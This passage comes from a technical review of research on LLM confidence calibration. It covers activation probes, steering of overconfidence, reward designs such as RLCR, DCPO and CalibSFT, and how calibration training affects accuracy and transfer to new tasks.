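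The fourth phase showed that a model's rule for using its confidence can be quite different from the rule it was given. When GPT-4o's rescaled token confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at an instructed threshold of about 46%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would have been 80%. A developer might therefore change how often a model answers by training this rule, without changing its confidence.

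The study also used probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variance in token confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding either confidence measure to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

Thousands of activations unsurprisingly predict more than a single confidence score does, but the result implies that training could work in two ways. It could change one readout and leave the other alone, or it could change the shared state and affect both readouts and the decision to answer. However, a probe of that state predicted correctness slightly less well than token confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

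In the trivia experiment, the activations before the answer were much less informative, and steering them didn't affect the ratings. The question format may explain the difference. A model given four options in the prompt can evaluate them before choosing one, but in free-text trivia it has no answer to evaluate until it has written one.

### Changing the rating after the answer

*Wired for Overconfidence* describes a more targeted intervention. Two 3-billion-parameter models answered factual questions, then rated their confidence in those answers from 0 to 99 in a second step. The researchers looked for internal components that raised confidence in wrong answers, using cases where the model's confidence fell sharply when they replaced a confident wrong answer with the correct one. The components may therefore partly respond to whether an answer is the one the model would have given.

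Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and the top ten were largely the same across three datasets. Weakening the overconfidence signal in those ten during the rating step reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. A check on a 7-billion-parameter model also showed a large improvement. The answers did not change because they were already fixed.

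In the Llama result, the steering strength with the best ECE had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a slightly lower strength did (0.146, with an ECE of 0.063). The answers were the same at both strengths, so the extra steering almost certainly moved the model closer to Model B by making its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) tries to avoid this by intervening only when a probe classifies an answer as wrong but confident. This requires a probe accurate enough to distinguish those answers from others.

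### What calibration training changes inside a model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internals before and after calibration training. They trained it using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty on the confidence stated at the end. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Almost all the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities was at the digit that states the confidence, with little difference in the reasoning. The activations at that digit had nearly the same geometry in both models. In every layer, their similarity score was close to 1, the value for identical geometry.

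Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token predictions to see how the confidence digit emerged. In the original model, right and wrong answers both ended with high digits. After training, the late layers shifted the predicted digit lower for many wrong answers. They suggest that the original model already had a signal of uncertainty, and that training mainly changed a late step that turns this signal into words.

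In a second training run, the model learned to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The weights changed by a similar amount and in similar places, but this time the geometry of the late layers changed substantially. The size of a weight update is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes a model's internal representations.

Other results fit the idea that the signal exists before calibration training. Steering vectors that Miao and Ungar extracted from base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, moving Llama's mean stated confidence between 11% and 96%. Du (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training.

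The late step is probably not a simple temperature control. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) describes "entropy neurons" in a language model's final layer as regulating confidence, but Du found that they could not explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models.

The evidence for a late change is suggestive but incomplete. The similarity measure can miss changes in directions that account for little of the overall variation, and a confidence signal might lie in one of those directions. Small changes in token probabilities can also add up over a long response. Exact-match accuracy on five factual benchmarks rose from 24.5% before training to 27.4% after, so at least some answers changed. A more direct test would compare the trained model's stated confidence with a probe on the original model. If the two ranked answers equally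 well, training need not have created any new information.

Even if the signal is already inside the model, reinforcement learning may not connect it to the stated number. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B with a similar reward, none of which moved stated confidence. In the longest run, mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so better settings might have worked. But GRPO can reinforce low ratings only if the model sometimes produces them, whereas supervised fine-tuning can use examples that contain them.

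## Training the confidence part separately

RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which Damani and colleagues propose in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trains the answer and the stated confidence on a single reward, which is the correctness score minus the squared error of the confidence. Several other methods train the two on different signals, which should make it easier to change one without changing the other.

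### One response, two rewards

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which Ma and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, splits each response into two blocks. The first contains the reasoning and the answer. The second follows a special marker and contains only the confidence, a number from 0 to 1.

For each question the model writes eight responses, and a checker marks each answer $a$ as right (1) or wrong (0). That mark is the reward for the first block. The reward for the second block is minus the distance between the stated confidence $c$ and a target $t$:

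$$r_{\text{conf}} = -|c - t|, \qquad t = \lambda \bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a,$$

where $\bar a$ is the share of the eight answers that are right. At the default setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the outcome of this one answer. DCPO then compares each block's reward with the rewards for the same block in the other responses, which gives every response two advantages instead of one. A mask makes each advantage act only on the tokens of its own block.

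Suppose six of the eight answers are right, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and the two wrong answers have stated confidences of 90% and 40%. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Response | Plain GRPO, all tokens | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, answer tokens | DCPO, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% (six responses) | +0.58 | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, 90% | −1.73 | −2.17 | −1.73 | −2.65 |
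| Wrong, 40% | −1.73 | −1.19 | −1.73 | +0.38 |

Plain GRPO and RLCR both make the "40%" less likely because it belongs to a response with a wrong answer. But RLCR penalizes the "40%" less than the "90%" in the other wrong response, so over many groups the model can still learn to state lower confidence after a mistake. DCPO makes the wrong solution less likely and the "40%" more likely in the same update.

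### Why the absolute error needs a group average

The confidence reward in DCPO uses the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. If the target were only the outcome of each answer, the expected error of reporting $c$ would be

$$0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c.$$

When seven answers in ten are right, the expected absolute error is lowest at $c = 1$. Reporting 100% gives an expected error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70%, the true rate. This is because absolute error is minimized by reporting the median outcome, which here is "right". If the target is instead the group average of 0.7, the error becomes $|c - 0.7|$, and the best report is 70%.

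Ma and colleagues justify the group average mainly by its lower noise, since the variance of an average over $G$ answers is $1/G$ of the variance of a single outcome. But they mix single outcomes back in, which brings back part of the problem. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the targets in this example are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and always reporting 85% earns the most reward. With a squared error and the same targets, the best report would be 70%. Their theorem that DCPO's confidence ends up matching accuracy assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward they used.

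The flaw did little damage in practice. On five mathematics tests, training on single outcomes alone gave an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.128 for the mixture, although accuracy was about 2 points lower. This is probably because the 70% example is a hard case for absolute error. When a model can often tell that an answer is almost certainly right or wrong, a report of 100% or 0% is close to the truth. Training on the group average alone was worse, with an ECE of 0.209. It also gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same target, so it teaches the model how hard a question is, but not whether a particular answer contains a mistake.

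### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues argue that separate training is necessary because training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Their proof is for a single question. Each possible response $y$ has a correctness $R(y)$, which is 0 or 1, and a confidence $\phi(y)$ between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy on the question is the average of $R$ over its responses, and its overall confidence $\bar c$ is the average of $\phi$.

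The proof assumes that the model is overconfident, so $\bar c$ exceeds the accuracy, and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Let $\ell$ be the calibration loss, which grows with $\bar c$ when the model is overconfident. The inner product of the gradient that improves accuracy and the gradient that improves calibration is then

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0.$$

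A negative value means that a small step toward one goal is a step away from the other. Suppose half of a model's responses are right with 95% confidence and half are wrong with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 90%, which is too high for its accuracy of 50%. Making the right responses more likely raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence. Making the wrong, less confident responses more likely lowers both.

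The same example shows a gap in the proof. If the share of right responses rises from 50% to 60%, the average confidence rises only from 90% to 91%, so the difference between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. Calibration improves along with accuracy. The proof misses this because it treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as a constant, although every training step changes it. For a squared loss, adding the missing term gives an inner product of

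$$2(\bar c - \bar R)\,\bar R\,(1-\bar R)\,(1 - d),$$

where $\bar R$ is the accuracy and $d$ is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since $d$ can't be larger than 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

The argument may still apply to a shared reward that uses a group average as a fixed target. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258. But the argument doesn't apply to RLCR, which compares the confidence in each response with whether that response was right. In the example, RLCR's penalty is 0.0025 for the right responses and 0.7225 for the wrong ones, so both parts of the reward favor the right responses. The penalty can be lower for a wrong answer at 10% confidence (0.01) than for a right one at 60% (0.16), but the reward of 1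 for the right answer outweighs the difference.

DCPO's mask controls which tokens each reward acts on, but the same weights produce both blocks, so the two rewards can still interfere with each other.

### Training on an answer that is already fixed

A simpler way to separate the two is to treat the answer as part of the prompt, as Lin, Hilton and Evans did in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), before RLVR was common. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence when shown an arithmetic question and its own answer. The target was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so right and wrong answers to the same type of question had the same target.

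*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed targets with reinforcement learning. The model first answers a trivia question. In a separate step, it is given the question and its answer and states a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is $\ln c$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, with a cap because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Training acts only on the confidence tokens.

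For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, this training lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the original model's activations had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82), so the trained model's stated confidence ranked its answers better than the probe did. In four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. These results are some of the best evidence that confidence can be trained independently of answers when the answers are short and factual. They may not carry over to mathematics, where a small change in the weights could disrupt a long chain of reasoning.

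Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, also train confidence on a fixed question and answer, but they reward the order of the confidence reports. They sample several completions to estimate how likely each response is to be right, then reward the model for reporting more confidence in responses with higher estimates. They report better calibration and error detection, with accuracy largely preserved. Rewarding order alone doesn't set the scale of the reports, so such a method would need other information to set it.

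### Using the probabilities of the confidence tokens

In all the reinforcement learning methods above, the model samples one number and gets a score for it. ConfTuner, which did better than ADVICE in the comparison by Seo and colleagues, uses the probabilities of all the numbers the model might have stated. If the model gives probability $q_k$ to stating the confidence $c_k$, and the outcome is $z$, the loss is

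$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k q_k\,(c_k - z)^2.$$

This loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its reported confidence many times. It is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the available number closest to its true chance of being right. ConfTuner applies the loss directly to the confidence tokens, so it needs neither a reward nor comparisons between responses.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, go further and drop the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After each answer, the model writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it. The software then computes the confidence from the scores $s_H$ and $s_L$ that the model gives the two tokens:

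$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_H - s_L)}}.$$

The confidence $c$ is a smooth function of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error. $c$ can take any value between 0 and 1, but a user sees it only if the software displays it.

Sampling a single confidence score evidently discards useful information. Fan and colleagues replaced each score from the finished GRPO model with the average over the digits the model could have generated. On mathematics tests, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training or any change to the answers.

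CREDO trains the answer with a correctness reward and the confidence with its own loss, but answer training gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence, such as confident mistakes. In a single run with Qwen3-8B, removing this extra weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%. A more separate version, in which plain GRPO trained the answers and an added output layer learned to predict correctness, reached 70.2% accuracy with nearly the same calibration (an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO). In that experiment, separate training was therefore enough for good calibration, but letting confidence affect answer training improved accuracy.

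### Models that rarely state a low number

Reinforcement learning on sampled confidence numbers can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes states, a more basic problem that separate rewards don't solve. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. In each model, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers were concentrated at the same few high values as right ones.

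Training for calibration did not spread out the models' stated confidence much. In groups of eight responses, models being trained with RLCR, DCPO or CoCA (in which the model states its confidence before answering) used fewer than 5.3 different values on average. During training, their ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but their AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. This resembles the change from Model A to Model B. On the final tests, which vary more in difficulty, RLCR improved AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. Even so, the RLCR model was 39 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

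Wang and colleagues explain this with the gradient of the expected reward. Suppose that after some response the model states the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that this number has an expected reward of $u_i$, and that the average expected reward over all numbers is $\bar u$. The gradient for the score of $c_i$ before softmax is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

Training on the Brier score therefore barely raises the probability of a number that the model almost never states, however well that number would score. Suppose the true chance of being right is 40%, and the model nearly always says 90% but says 40% with probability $\pi_i = 0.001$. Saying 40% would earn 0.25 more on average, so the gradient on the logit for "40%" is about 0.00025. In supervised fine-tuning with "40%" as the target, the gradient on the same logit is $1 - \pi_i$, or 0.999, about 4,000 times as large.

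Sampling makes the problem worse, since only about one in 125 groups of eight samples would contain a "40%". ConfTuner avoids the sampling but still has the small gradient. Its good results with Gemma 2 9B suggest that a small gradient isn't always an obstacle. The calculation may also explain why supervised fine-tuning worked in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* when GRPO did not.

### CalibSFT

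Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model first answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and its own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the target is 95% for right responses and 45% for wrong ones, which averages 90% across all responses. DCPO uses the same kind of mixed targets, but CalibSFT trains the model to imitate examples containing them, so the absolute-error problem doesn't arise.

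Before any selection, 61% of the resulting targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model never or always solved those questions. CalibSFT therefore uses 349 responses for each of 100 target values and replaces the original confidence in each response with the target.

After this balancing, the examples no longer reflect how often the model is right, so the proof that the targets preserve calibration no longer applies. In practice, balancing slightly improved ECE, from 0.164 to 0.142, and slightly worsened AUROC, from 0.82 to 0.80. The main gain was more variety in the confidence values the model reported. Wang and colleagues measure this by the effective number of values, which is the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy as the model's reports. Balancing raised it from 3.3 to 29.9.

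The loss has two equally weighted parts. One trains the model on the reasoning and answers of correct responses only, and the other trains it on the confidence stated in all responses. This way, the model learns to state low confidence after a wrong solution without learning to write wrong solutions.

In an experiment with this loss, a token mask did little to protect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained on the confidence tokens alone, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests fell from the original model's 59.3% to 43.6%. Adding the loss on correct solutions brought it back to 58.5%. The confidence loss acted only on confidence tokens in both cases, so the damage must have come through the shared weights.

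Rewarding Doubt also trains only the confidence tokens, yet the model's accuracy hardly changed. It used LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, and reinforced numbers that the model had stated itself. Teaching a model to state numbers it almost never uses probably takes larger weight changes. The difference between short trivia answers and long mathematical solutions may also matter.

CalibSFT improved the average results of all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. The table shows three of them on the mathematics tests.

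| Reinforcement learning method | CalibSFT first? | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Effective number of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | No | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 6.9 |
| RLCR | Yes | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 49.4 |
| DCPO | No | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.78 | 4.4 |
| DCPO | Yes | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.85 | 27.1 |
| Rewarding Doubt | No | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.81 | 3.5 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Yes | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.87 | 32.0 |

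Without CalibSFT, the two methods that train confidence separately used fewer confidence values than RLCR did and ranked answers slightly worse. The model's outputs before reinforcement learning seem to matter more for useful confidence than whether the rewards are separate. However, sampling the 50 responses per question for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 needed for 200 steps of RLCR.

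### Does a shared reward cost accuracy?

The main advantage Ma and colleagues claim for separate rewards is better accuracy. Their own results support this, but the results are less consistent in two later studies that used RLCR and DCPO as baselines.

| Study, model and tests | Correctness reward only | RLCR (shared reward) | DCPO (separate rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
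| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, the same tests | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics tests | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, the same tests | 66.0% | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, the same tests | 46.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% |

Part of the loss in the first row may come from the prompt. The 60.4% for plain GRPO is its score when it only had to answer. When Ma and colleagues also asked the same model for its confidence, it scored 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. However, the GRPO model had not been trained with that format, while RLCR and DCPO had. The prompt therefore doesn't explain why RLCR scored lower than DCPO.

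Chance probably explains some of the 4.3-point gap between RLCR and DCPO. The average gives the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. The two methods tied on MATH-500 at 90.2%, and the 8.8-point difference on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems. But a similar gap appears with Qwen3-14B, and DCPO also averaged higher on three coding tests, at 51.5% to RLCR's 48.2%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce repeated differences in the same direction.

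Wang and colleagues found no such loss, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave nearly the same averages (65.5% for RLCR and 64.7% for DCPO). Fan and colleagues also used three seeds for their 8-billion-parameter model, and DCPO's 4.0-point lead there is about three times the standard error. They trained their smaller models only once each, and those models show no loss from RLCR relative to plain GRPO.

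Differences in how the studies select training questions could explain some of this. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and seven responses state 90% confidence while the eighth states 80%. RLCR gives the eighth a slightly better reward, −0.64 instead of −0.81. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns this difference into an advantage of +2.65. Every token of the eighth response then becomes more likely, including its wrong reasoning. DCPO gives the answer tokens of all eight responses an advantage of zero, and only the confidence tokens change.

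This couldn't happen when Wang and colleagues tested RLCR and DCPO, because they filtered out uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The other two studies list no such filter in their training settings. Uniform groups are also common, since most of the raw CalibSFT targets came from questions that Qwen3-8B always or never solved. If this is the explanation, the harm from sharing rewards would be a side effect of normalizing them within uniform groups, and a developer could avoid it without separating the rewards. It can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller models of Fan and colleagues show no clear harm even without the filter.

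Response length may matter too. Ma and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and limited responses to 3,000 tokens, while the other two studies allowed about 8,000 in their mathematics runs. Hard competition problems often need long solutions, so under a tight limit, a reward that changes response length even slightly could change accuracy. DCPO's responses were about as long as plain GRPO's, at roughly 1,300 tokens, but Ma and colleagues give no figure for RLCR.

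The gradient-conflict argument implies a loss of accuracy wherever a model is overconfident, and all of these models were overconfident before training. The mixed results suggest that the loss depends on the training setup instead. Training RLCR and DCPO in the same code, with and without the filter and over several seeds, would test this.

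## Side effects on answers and transfer to new tasks

In the CalibSFT experiments, training on the confidence tokens alone lowered accuracy on mathematics by almost 16 points. An earlier experiment had the opposite result.

### Self-checking without examples of self-checking

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each model first solved every training problem ten times, and the fraction of correct answers became the target confidence for that problem. The model then learned to state that confidence after one of its own solutions. The loss excluded the solution, and no training example showed the model how to check its work.

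After training, both models wrote longer solutions and got more of them right, including on two tests that were not part of the training.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 | 0.207 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 | 0.473 | 0.178 |
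| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% | 69.6% | 250 | 292 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 445 | 478 | 0.379 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% | 56.8% | 106 | 115 | 0.166 | 0.111 |

About 20% of Llama's GSM8K solutions now included self-checking phrases such as "recalculate", up from under 1.5%. The checks were most common when the model went on to state low confidence. At the lowest confidence level, its solutions were nearly five times as long as the original model's average.

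The change seems to depend on the content of the confidence labels. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, Llama's solutions were about 13 tokens longer than the original model's, instead of 62, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The accuracy difference between the two training runs is only about 28 of 1,320 questions, so the difference in length is the stronger evidence.

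A loss on the last few tokens can affect the reasoning because the weight changes apply at every position. To predict its confidence, the model has to detect signs that the solution may be wrong, and training may strengthen its internal representation of those signs. The same representation helps determine the next word, so strengthening it may also make the model more likely to write "recalculate" halfway through a solution. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

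This side effect is welcome for users, but it means the method did not train confidence strictly independently of the answers, which changed even though the training signal was only about confidence. A developer who uses this method to correct a finished model's confidence has to test its answers again, because the next side effect may be harmful.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions, each with the model's most common answer and a confidence target. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The confidence targets probably didn't cause this drop. In an earlier run, nearly all the targets were high, so the model learned nothing useful about confidence, yet accuracy fell by almost the same amount, to 49.6%. Training on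 the answers themselves is a more likely cause.

The same model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Trivia training is unlikely to have added that much knowledge, and a change in how the model formatted its answers may explain much of the gain. A control model trained on shuffled confidence targets scored 56.1%, but the grading software could read only 66 of its 498 answers.

### Confidence before or after the answer

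In Jang and colleagues' main experiment, the model gave its confidence after its solution, so the number couldn't influence the solution in the same response. Their results show that training can still change the model's reasoning, although they describe this order as one that does not interfere with it.

When the model stated its confidence before solving the problem, its accuracy fell below the original model's. Accuracy fell most without a penalty for departing from the original model's solutions. With this order, the stated confidence, such as "20%", is part of the model's input while it solves the problem, and the loss does not train it to solve problems after writing a confidence.

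Stating confidence first doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first was the share of correct answers across several attempts at the question, and for the second, whether the particular answer was correct. Accuracy on mathematics was only 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with training for correctness alone. The reward included correctness, which probably helped preserve accuracy.

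A developer can also use the confidence a model states before solving a problem to improve its answers. Jang and colleagues told their Llama model to try another approach whenever this confidence was 30% or less. This affected 226 GSM8K problems, and the model got about 106 more of them right. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Most studies look for side effects by comparing average accuracy before and after training, which misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and confidence training makes 10 of its right answers wrong and 10 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 20 answers have changed, and more may have if the model also replaced some wrong answers with different wrong ones.

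Such changes can even be mistaken for an improvement in the model's confidence reports. Model C from the first section reports 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 right, and reports 40% on the other 40 questions and gets 16 right. Suppose the 10 answers that become wrong are all in the 40% group, while 6 of the 10 that become right are in the 90% group and 4 are in the 40% group. The model now gets all 60 of its high-confidence answers right and 10 of the other 40. Its AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.93 and its Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.09, although its accuracy and its confidence on every question are unchanged.

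A model that samples its answers will switch some of them without any training, so counting the switches isn't enough either. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always gets 50 right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average accuracy is 70%, but two runs of the same model will differ on about 20 questions, with about 10 switching from right to wrong and about 10 from wrong to right. A fair test would compare the agreement between the original and trained models with the agreement between two runs of the original, or use greedy decoding for both models.

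No published study of confidence training appears to report this kind of agreement. The closest study is *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which follows individual samples through ordinary fine-tuning and checks whether each output's quality and confidence move in the same direction. But the training did not target confidence, and two different answers can have the same quality. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts how many answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but between two turns of a conversation rather than before and after training.

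Another approach is to keep the text fixed. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *LOVEC* (2025), a trained model adds a confidence score to each sentence of a finished response, so different models can score the same text. This measures the quality of the scores separately from the writing, but it doesn't show what the trained model would have written itself.

Accuracy can also hold up on the training task but fall on other tasks. When Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on mathematics was within one percentage point of that of a model trained for correctness alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the RLCR model scored 43% and the correctness-only model scored 60%. Their 7-billion-parameter model did not lose accuracy in this way.

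### A small model trained on mathematics

If confidence training teaches a model to recognize its own uncertainty, the improvement should carry over to subjects outside the training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

They started from a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence $p$ is at least some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining earns $2t-1$. The model doesn't know the threshold, so its reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, this average is

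$$\int_0^p (2z-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2pz - p^2 = z - (p-z)^2.$$

The reward is the same as in RLCR, so it trains the answers as well as the confidence. Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

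| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.838 |

After training, the small model's calibration error was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge.

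Gemini and the trained 4B model have matching calibration errors but behave very differently. Adding each model's calibration error to its accuracy suggests that Gemini's confidence averaged close to 100%, with about half its answers right, while the 4B model's averaged about 52%, with 6% right. The 4B model was still far too confident, and reporting 50% on every question would have improved its Brier score to 0.25.

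The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is better evidence of a skill, because reporting lower confidence would not by itself have caused it. But some of that rise may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general. On 100 hard mathematics problems, training for correctness alone had already raised the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.786, and the SimpleQA comparison doesn't include the stated confidence of a model trained only for correctness.

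### A general skill or a lower default

A model could lower its calibration error on a new task just by reporting lower confidence everywhere. Finlay and colleagues' experiments include a close example, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with a simplified version of CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before reasoning. It answered 83% of mathematics questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51, about chance. Adding accuracy and ECE gives a mean confidence of about 80% on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, even though the model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. It had apparently learned to report about 80% confidence on every question, which is well calibrated only on tasks where its accuracy is also about 80%.

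Random labels can produce a similar effect. In Jang and colleagues' control run, where the labels carried no information about individual questions, Llama's ECE on GSM8K was about 0.11, roughly half the original model's.

Other models in the CALIBER study did learn something that carried over to new tasks. When the 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics to state its confidence before and after reasoning, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.60 to 0.86. Training for correctness alone lowered it to 0.51. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence statements, AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.84, but ECE was 0.256 instead of 0.111. As with the question-only predictor of Kadavath and colleagues, the ranking by confidence transferred to a new task better than the calibration did.

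To investigate what a model learns to track, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. A probe on each model's activations made the prediction. The models could not answer questions with the added weights, so the researchers took the answers from the original models.

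On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On less familiar subjects, they tracked how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whether or not the favored option was correct. Yax and colleagues measure this concentration as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1%, but the concentration is 0.88. A prediction based on concentration would therefore be high, and the model would miss its own error.

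The models learned to track concentration early in training, and this ability carried over between subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and could do so only on questions similar to the training data. For example, a model trained on arithmetic tracked its accuracy on other kinds of arithmetic, but on medical questions it tracked only concentration. Models therefore seem to have a general ability to read their own uncertainty, but it can't detect errors they make consistently. These results cover fairly small models answering without reasoning.

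### Other judgments, agents and conversations

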